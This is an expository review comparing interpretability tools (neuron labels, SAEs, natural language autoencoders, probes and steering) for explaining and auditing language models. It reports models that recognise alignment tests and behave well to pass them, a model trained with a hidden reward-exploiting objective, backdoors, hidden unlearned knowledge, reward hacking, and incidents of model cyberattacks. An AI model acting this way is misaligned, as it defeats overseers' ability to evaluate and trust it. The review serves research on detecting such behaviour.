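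Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and resemble one another. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region. Similarly, the northernmost towns in France are flat and near the sea, while those in Italy are in the Alps, but neither fact explains what "north" means.

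These "neurons" are more like the individual numbers in a residual stream than like MLP neurons. There is no particular reason to expect such numbers to be more meaningful than other directions, so it is unsurprising that they did no better than random ones. The study is therefore only weak evidence against MLP neurons, though it is strong evidence against labelling anything based on its top examples from one collection of sentences. Testing the labels on held-out sentences from the same collection would probably not have exposed the problem. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several collections, and they did find some directions along which particular words became steadily more or less common in all four of theirs.

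*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that promote one particular next token may avoid the illusion because they are more likely to behave consistently across contexts. It also takes its examples from the Pile, a varied collection of text, and the strongest examples in each set come from at least two of the Pile's parts. The paper notes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

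### False alarms in GPT-4's best labels

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested 300 of GPT-4's most confident labels for GPT-2 XL's neurons, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each one in a sentence. The researchers checked whether the neuron was active on those words and phrases. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fitted the label.

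The labels had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50, so false alarms and misses were both common. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. Labels paired with random neurons had an F1 score of zero, compared with 0.56 for the real pairs, so GPT-4's labels contained some information about their neurons. But among these 300 labels, those with higher simulation scores did not tend to have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1), though the narrow range of simulation scores would have weakened any relation.

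The original score could miss false alarms because it used only ten passages, five that activated the neuron most strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The test can expose the mistake only if "2001" appears in one of the random passages. If one passage in 1,000 contains it, the chance of that is

1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.005

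The label can therefore get a perfect score in 99.5% of tests even though half of what it predicts is wrong. The stricter test avoids this by including text written to contain "2001". It may be too strict in another way, because it counts any activation above zero.

The researchers also tested whether the labels identify neurons that the model uses. If certain neurons carry the year in "The year after 2023 is", giving them the activations they have in "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. The researchers ran such tests on tasks like naming capitals and changing verb tense, replacing the activations of whole groups of neurons at once.

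On most tasks, groups of neurons chosen by their labels had no more effect than random groups of the same size, though labels about numbers did somewhat better. Groups chosen by how closely their activations tracked the concept had much larger effects, and in the first layer the best 20% of neurons accounted for 80% of the total effect. More effective groups therefore existed that the labels did not identify, so the weakness of single neurons can't fully explain the poor result.

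Newer methods that write their own test sentences, such as SAGE, address some of these errors. Vague wording is harder to fix. More than 30% of GPT-4's labels contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes pasta. Such questions have to be settled before a test can show that the label is wrong. The paper suggests that explanations might be better written in a programming language than in English.

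### Good labels for random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether label scores depend on the model having learned anything. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread. The copies could not predict text. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote and scored labels for 100 latents from each SAE.

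In the larger models, fuzzing scores for the random copies were close to those for the trained originals. Scores fell to about chance only in a further control, where every occurrence of a word received a new random embedding. This suggests that the random copies did well because a random network still turns each occurrence of a word such as "tasks" into similar activations. An SAE can then find a latent for the word, and a label that mentions the word will predict when the latent is active.

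Such a label may be true of the text that activates the latent, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the model had learned the concept. Other labels for the random copies were bad. One latent was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its label was about people or organisations with authority.

Heap and colleagues did find a way to distinguish trained models from random copies, by measuring how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, while latents in the random copies mostly responded to one or a few tokens. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate labels. The researchers conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that SAEs find something of interest in trained models, but they do not conclude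 that SAEs find nothing.

Model size seems to affect how well label scores distinguish trained models from random ones. Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in one-layer models, and Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap in their smallest models.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept the language model intact and restricted what the SAE could learn. In their most successful control, each latent's writing direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. For Gemma 2 2B, the labels for these restricted SAEs scored 0.88, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs.

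This is less damaging than it sounds, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves plenty of room for learning. A latent can combine 0.8 of its random direction with 0.6 of a learned direction at right angles to it. Its cosine similarity with the learned direction is then 0.6, compared with about 0.02 for a typical pair of unrelated directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions. SAEs whose writing directions were fixed did worse, explaining 58% of the variance instead of 85% and scoring about 0.6 instead of 0.73 on a test of changing one fact about a subject while preserving others. When the reading directions were random and fixed, only about 30% of latents had label scores above 0.7. The usual scores can therefore detect a badly restricted SAE, though a moderately restricted one passes.

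Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. An SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its directions are wrong, which is a concern for any method judged mainly by reconstruction.

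### What NLAs get right

NLAs depend on reconstruction even more than SAEs do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check the descriptions from their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6. Haiku extracted individual claims about the input text from the descriptions and compared them with that text.

| Kind of claim | Example | Share supported by the text |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text is about historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty | 64% |
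| Named entity | The text mentions a historical figure called Jungjong | 28% |
| Specific detail | An exact quotation | 24% |

Most false claims were still related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA's description included the name of a chronicle that the passage did not mention. The researchers therefore advise reading descriptions for their themes, trusting a specific claim more if it recurs at several tokens, and checking factual claims against the original text.

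They tested the advice about recurrence by running the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text. Claims at the final token were more often true if they had also appeared at earlier tokens. Deleting a true claim also damaged the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

All this evidence concerns claims about the input, which anyone can check by reading the input. People mostly want NLAs for claims about what the model is planning or suspects, which can't be checked against any text. The advice may work equally well for those claims, but these tests don't show that it does.

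### An NLA that starts from false guesses

An NLA's warm start uses Claude's guesses about what the target model might be thinking. In 2026, another group of researchers changed these guesses for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to test how much the finished descriptions depend on them.

The researchers first added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every guess. The verbalizer learned to end every description with this sentence, but reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 steps. The researchers then had Claude work a love of Carthage into its guesses, which should have been harder to remove. Carthage still appeared in 9% of descriptions after 100 steps and in 0.6% after 200. By the end, two of 1,000 descriptions mentioned it, and neither expressed affection for it.

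Training probably removed the praise of Carthage because descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and the praise took up space without helping the reconstructor tell one activation from another. This is encouraging, but it shows only that training removes useless content. Training may not remove a false statement that helps the reconstructor identify an activation.

In one experiment, the researchers told Claude to make every statement in its guesses false but related to the text. They compared the resulting NLA with a control that started from ordinary guesses. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims in descriptions of 1,000 new texts. The researchers call a claim "plausible" if it is true of the text, because nobody knows what the activation itself represents.

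| | Ordinary guesses | Deliberately false guesses |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The false NLA and the ordinary control ended with nearly the same reconstruction score, although the control's claims were about ten times as likely to be plausible. Reinforcement learning made the false NLA slightly more truthful and the control much less truthful.

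### Why false text can rebuild an activation

Suppose a verbalizer writes "cat" whenever the text is about dogs and "dog" whenever it is about cats. The reconstructor can learn to reverse the swap and rebuild both kinds of activation perfectly, even though every description is false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues more generally that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while giving a wrong account of it. Testing on new text wouldn't expose the error, because the reconstructor can reverse the swap there too. *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* reports an FVE of 0.71 for Anthropic's public NLAs on held-out text.

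An ordinary warm start makes a complete swap unlikely because the reconstructor first learns to read "dog" in its usual sense. The false guesses removed that protection. But they were still partly true, because Claude almost always quoted the last word of the passage correctly even when it invented everything else.

This may explain much of the result. When the researchers trained another NLA on only the last paragraph of Claude's ordinary guesses, which describes the end of the text, it reached an FVE of 0.67. A description that gets the last word right can therefore score nearly as well as a full one, whatever else it contains. The false claims may also carry information. If Claude invents different things for different texts in a consistent way, the reconstructor could learn to infer the text from what Claude invented.

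Anthropic's results provide weak evidence that false claims can improve reconstruction. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model rewrite descriptions to remove contradictions, reconstruction became substantially worse. Two contradictory claims cannot both be true, but each may help the reconstructor recover the activation. However, the rewriting may also have removed some true claims, which could explain the worse reconstruction.

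The experiments with false guesses used one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as in Anthropic's setup for the same model. The judge also counted nonsensical claims as false, and these NLAs often produced garbled descriptions, which lowers the percentage of true claims. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 made far more true claims even though its reconstruction score was lower (an FVE of 0.61). A stronger model may therefore produce more truthful descriptions, but its reconstruction score would not be the reason to believe them.

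It is unclear whether training usually makes descriptions less truthful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. But Chen (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that standard training made descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details.

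Chen's proposed remedy, Flow-NLA, changes what the reconstructor predicts. Suppose one description implies that a value is equally likely to be −1 or 1, while another implies a bell curve around 0 with the same variance. The best single guess is 0 in both cases, with the same expected error, so ordinary training doesn't favor the more informative description. Flow-NLA instead models all the activations that fit a description and rewards the verbalizer for making the real one probable. In tests on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, it kept the gains in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing's extensions to NLAs also reduced the number of false claims.

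*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) sets a stricter standard than reconstruction. It requires each claim to be both true of the activation and grounded in it, so one correct claim can't make up for several false ones.

### Which checks catch which errors

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting activations on held-out text | Labels that fit only the passages the explainer received | False alarms on rare text, and patterns found in only one collection |
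| Writing new text to fit a label | False alarms, such as "2001" | Activating text that the label leaves out |
| Intervention | Components that the model doesn't use as described | False claims that the intervention doesn't test |
| Agreement across tokens | Details that an NLA invents once | Mistakes that it makes consistently |
| Random controls | High scores that don't depend on what the model learned | Which individual labels are false |

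A true description can also reveal nothing about the model. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) compared a language model given only the original input with methods that translate activations into text. The language model did as well or better on tests of extracting facts, so a method may pass these tests just by recovering the input text, as seen in activation oracles. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably also do well on their five tests of NLA descriptions. Their steering experiments with edited descriptions are better evidence, but changing "rabbit" to "mouse" tests only the claims about the rhyme, and the rest of the description could still be false.

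Tests of prediction and tests of intervention can also give different results for the same component. Munigety studied SAE latents in GPT-2 small that respond to particular names, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". When he changed the wording or setting of the sentences, the latents stayed active in the same pattern, but their effects on the answer became much weaker. More selective latents also tended to have smaller effects (correlation −0.56). Even with fifteen of these latents switched off at once, the model was correct on 98% of prompts. This was a small study of one task.

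## Do these methods beat simpler tools?

Even if a model has many equally good sets of components, and some descriptions of them are false, the methods could still be worth their cost if they do useful jobs better than the alternatives. There are four main alternatives, all of them cheap:

- A **linear probe** computes w · x + b from an activation x, where w and b come from training on labelled examples.
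- **Difference-of-means steering** subtracts a model's average activation on one set of texts from its average on another, and adds the result to the activations as the model runs.
- **Prompting** means telling the model what to do, or asking a language model a question about a text.
- **Reading the output** means having a person or another model check what the model writes, including any written reasoning.

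Probes in particular are a strong baseline. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used probes to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the model being monitored, and they added almost no computation because they reuse activations the model already produces.

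### Detecting harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team reported testing whether SAEs help with a practical task, detecting when a user wants to do harm. They expected that a probe that uses only a few latents would not rely on accidental patterns in its training data, and so would work better than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar kinds of prompts.

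They trained probes on activations from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 prompts. The harmful prompts came from one public collection and the harmless ones from another. The researchers added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts and put some harmful-sounding text inside innocent requests, such as a request to count its words. A second test set of 3,850 prompts came from other collections and used jailbreaks and innocent requests that the probes had not been trained on.

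The scores below are AUROCs, which here give the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one.

| What the probe reads | Familiar kinds of prompt | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The original activation | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| The SAE's reconstruction of the activation | 0.002 lower | 0.048 lower |
| About 20 latents | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse than the original activation |

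Probes that read a single latent could not even fit the training data. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the ordinary probe.

The result for reconstructions is the most informative because the two probes differ only in their inputs. On new kinds of prompts, the probe on reconstructions puts about one pair in 20 in the wrong order, compared with about one in 1,000 for the ordinary probe. The SAE had therefore lost or distorted information relevant to harmful intent, and testing on familiar prompts would hardly have shown it.

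Smith and colleagues could not tell why the few-latent probes failed. The SAE may lack latents for some relevant concepts, or harmful intent may be a mixture of many concepts. If harmful intent were the sum of 100 independent and equally important latents, for example, the sum of any 20 would have a correlation of only √(20/100), or about 0.45, with the total. An ordinary probe could use all 100, so the SAE could be working as intended and still be the wrong tool for this task.

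SAEs did help Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts did so by responding to question marks, since only the harmless collection contained questions. The researchers corrected this before the main comparison, which presumably helped the ordinary probe too, so the scores leave out some of the SAEs' value.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes on 113 datasets, also in 2025. They focused on four conditions in which ordinary probes do poorly: too few examples, very unequal numbers of positive and negative examples, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. SAE probes did better than ordinary probes on some datasets, but worse on average in all four conditions. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* calls these results "substantially more negative" than the researchers' earlier ones.

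One exception involved a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences with many wrong labels. A single latent for grammatical correctness was about as accurate as the dataset's own labels. But Kantamneni and colleagues could also find dataset flaws without an SAE, by looking at the texts that an ordinary probe scored highest.

Goodfire objects that recent tests mostly used clean labels and test data similar to the training data, and so may underestimate how useful SAEs are in practice. This criticism is reasonable for many benchmarks but does not fit these two studies well, because Smith and colleagues deliberately changed the kind of prompt, and Kantamneni and colleagues tested both wrong labels and unfamiliar data.

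How a probe combines information from different tokens can matter more than whether it uses latents. In a study of biology-related misuse, Bricken and colleagues found that SAE probes had a slight advantage when they used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Such a probe can catch a single suspicious phrase that a probe on the last token might miss. But Smith and colleagues report that Kantamneni and colleagues found this approach did not consistently beat ordinary probes that learn how much weight to give each token.

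### Steering

SAEs also did badly in a 2025 comparison of steering methods by Wu and colleagues, which Smith and colleagues cite as one reason they reduced their work on SAEs. Wu and colleagues tested about a dozen methods on Gemma 2 models, both for detecting a concept in text and for making the model write about it. Difference of means was among the best methods for detection. Prompting was the best method for steering, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs were not competitive at either task.

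The labels may have been part of the problem. Wu and colleagues chose latents using descriptions of the text that activates them, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that such descriptions are poor predictors of a latent's effect on the output. Choosing latents better might therefore improve the steering results, though prompting would still be just as convenient.

Prompting cannot solve every problem. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an example with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%, partly because the model recognised the tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Telling the model to treat a test as real would help little, because that instruction would be part of the test.

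Anthropic's researchers instead subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. SAE researchers had hoped that dictionaries would supply cleaner directions than such comparisons do, so this is a strong result for simple tools. But steering can have side effects, so further work is needed to show that the loss of evaluation awareness caused the extra misbehaviour.

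Shone and Dunlap reported in November 2026 that neurons can also be used for steering. They had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search pick neurons for a topic in several open models, then steered the models with those neurons' output vectors. This worked about as well as methods that require training. The same approach generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

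Choosing neurons takes no labels and no training, so the searches are the fairer comparison for detection, though not a very demanding one. Prompting a language model to judge each text also needs no labels, but takes far more computation than checking a few neurons while the model runs.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Claude Opus 4.6 by editing NLA descriptions. They did this to show that the descriptions have some causal connection to the model's behaviour, and say they were not trying to outperform existing steering methods.

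Several of the uses the Qwen Team suggests for its SAEs also have simpler alternatives. Probes are a standard way to tell toxic text from harmless text. One could keep a model from slipping into Chinese by subtracting its average activation on English text from its average on Chinese text and suppressing the resulting direction. The results for other models give little reason to expect latents to do these jobs better.

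### Finding a planted objective

The best evidence for these methods comes from audits, where investigators must find what is wrong with a model without being told what to look for. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting errors in reward models, which score answers during training. They then gave the model to teams of researchers who did not know its objective.

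Three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, and their methods included using SAEs, searching the data, and trying to get the model to reveal the objective. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and failed. SAEs can help in such an investigation, and Google DeepMind lists finding a hidden goal among the successes of SAEs. But the comparison between teams does not show how much SAEs helped, because the successful teams also had the training data.

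Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise with AI agents as the investigators. Agents that could use an NLA found the root cause of the model's misalignment more effectively than agents with the baseline tools. They could also succeed without the data that had made the model misaligned, and the researchers had not trained the NLA on it either. This is a more realistic test for outside auditors, who often won't have a company's training data.

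It is also direct evidence that NLA descriptions are useful even though some of their claims are false. An agent can treat a description as a lead and test it by questioning the model. But all the agents investigated the same deliberately misaligned model, and a model that became misaligned by accident might be harder to diagnose. An agent assigned to an audit also has reason to suspect a problem from the start.

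Shone and Dunlap took another approach to audits by comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They tried this on models that researchers had deliberately given problems of three kinds:

- backdoors, which are behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off
- emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general
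- subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output has no obvious connection to it

They found neurons behind the trained behaviours and built auditing methods that work from the weights. These methods are especially promising for backdoors, because someone who only reads outputs may never try the trigger. However, they require the original model for comparison, so they are less useful for problems that were there before fine-tuning.

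Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. They found that most of the training methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, in some cases through mechanisms that resemble backdoors. Someone who saw only the models' lower test scores might conclude that the knowledge was gone. The difference matters for safety because hidden knowledge might be recoverable.

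### Known and unknown targets

Google DeepMind explains the mixed results by distinguishing two uses. SAEs are good for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but someone who already knows what to look for will do better by collecting examples of it. Most of the evidence fits this distinction. Researchers found the question-mark flaw by looking through latents, and NLA descriptions led Anthropic to faulty training data behind the unprompted replies in Russian. But harmful intent was a known target with thousands of labelled examples, and the ordinary probe performed better.

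The two kinds of tool can also work together. If a researcher uses an SAE or an NLA and finds signs that a model treats some users as Russian speakers, they can write examples of such users and train a probe on them to monitor every conversation. They then need the more expensive SAE or NLA only for the investigation.

However, beating probes at discovery is easy, because researchers have to choose in advance what a probe will detect. Discovery tools need to beat the other methods investigators can use, such as reading outputs, searching the training data and varying the prompts. Kantamneni and colleagues showed that even an ordinary probe can reveal unexpected flaws in a dataset. Researchers can also easily remember the successful discoveries and forget the hours spent on latents that revealed nothing useful.

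A fairer test would give two groups of investigators the same time, budget and access to data, but give only one group the tool. It would use many models with different problems, and some with none, so that it could also measure false alarms. The NLA audits come closest to this so far, but they cover only one model.

The distinction also leaves out targets that people can name but cannot easily find examples of. A probe for deception needs examples of the model deceiving someone, and staged lies may differ from real ones. The Google DeepMind team similarly says that realistic training data for evaluation awareness are very hard to make. Still, one pair of prompts was enough to find a useful direction in Sonnet 4.5, so the simpler tools can sometimes work even when realistic examples are scarce.

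False descriptions also do the most damage when researchers are using these methods for discovery. Researchers can find a probe's mistakes by testing it on labelled examples, but they have no labels for something they didn't expect. They have to check each finding another way, as Anthropic's researchers did when they searched the training data. Any comparison with simpler tools should include the effort those checks take.

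### How the laboratories responded

After the tests on harmful intent and similar results elsewhere, Smith and colleagues said that Google DeepMind's team would put less work into improving SAEs. They thought that a real breakthrough should have produced convincing uses more easily and that the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, though they did not consider them useless.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, the team announced a broader change. It no longer aims for a complete account of how a model works, and instead chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. It measures progress with "proxy tasks", such as stopping an unwanted behaviour in a current model. Its researchers try the simplest tools first and use more complicated ones only when those fail.

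The team's view of its earlier work helps explain the change. It had spent 2024 making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active latents, without knowing how accurate they needed to be for any purpose. It says it learned far more from a few practical tests. It also says many current methods struggle with the behaviour that now matters most, how large models use tools to work through long tasks.

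Anthropic's team kept the goal of full decomposition for longer, but had also changed direction by December 2026. In his announcement, Lindsey says the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Anthropic needs to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks by its models on real systems, and these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Another is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

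Explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has progressed faster. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on translation tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That caution fits the evidence on NLAs, which sometimes invent details. A monitor with this flaw can still point people to conversations worth checking, but a safeguard that has to work alone must not miss a dangerous one.

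Some companies that still work on decomposition also use simpler tools. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) trained probes to detect when a model is getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. It found a clear internal signal of this cheating and says the probes can detect the cheating in real time and at scale.

### The case for full decomposition

Critics of the pragmatic turn say that its supporters judge basic research too early. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability methods have to do the extra work of looking inside a model and still compete with methods that don't, so the research that continues is whatever improves a score, even if it explains nothing. It also argues that NLAs fail by both standards, because their descriptions are untraceable and may be invented.

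A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that the uses of the greatest scientific breakthroughs are almost impossible to predict. The reader's example is Newton, who could hardly have predicted how mechanics would change the world, especially if he had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years.

This is a good argument for letting some people work without an immediate use in mind, but it doesn't help decide which long-term projects to support. Many projects with no foreseeable use never turn out to be useful. The Google DeepMind team also allows exploratory work, provided researchers limit the time they spend on it and eventually test what they learned. The test can measure understanding, for example by checking whether they can predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from behaving deceptively. A decomposition that explained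 a model should do well on tests like that.

Cammarata gives a more specific reason for optimism. He thinks progress was slow because researchers wrongly believed they had to untangle the network with a second model before studying it. If neurons are already understandable, researchers can work on the network itself, and AI agents can run experiments on huge numbers of neurons. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. On this view, the failures of SAEs are weak evidence about whether full understanding is possible.

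The results on steering and on predicting neurons' activity give this argument some support. But Tigges and colleagues mostly tested neurons one at a time, so it is still unclear how they work in combination. Trained classifiers still usually detect harmful text better than neurons do.

The strongest reason to keep trying is that a complete and correct decomposition could in principle show that a model has no hidden objective, which none of the simpler tools can do. A probe can find only what someone trained it to find, and an audit that finds nothing may have missed the problem. No current decomposition method comes close. SAEs leave out part of the activation, neuron circuits are still too large to read, and parameter decomposition has worked only on small models.
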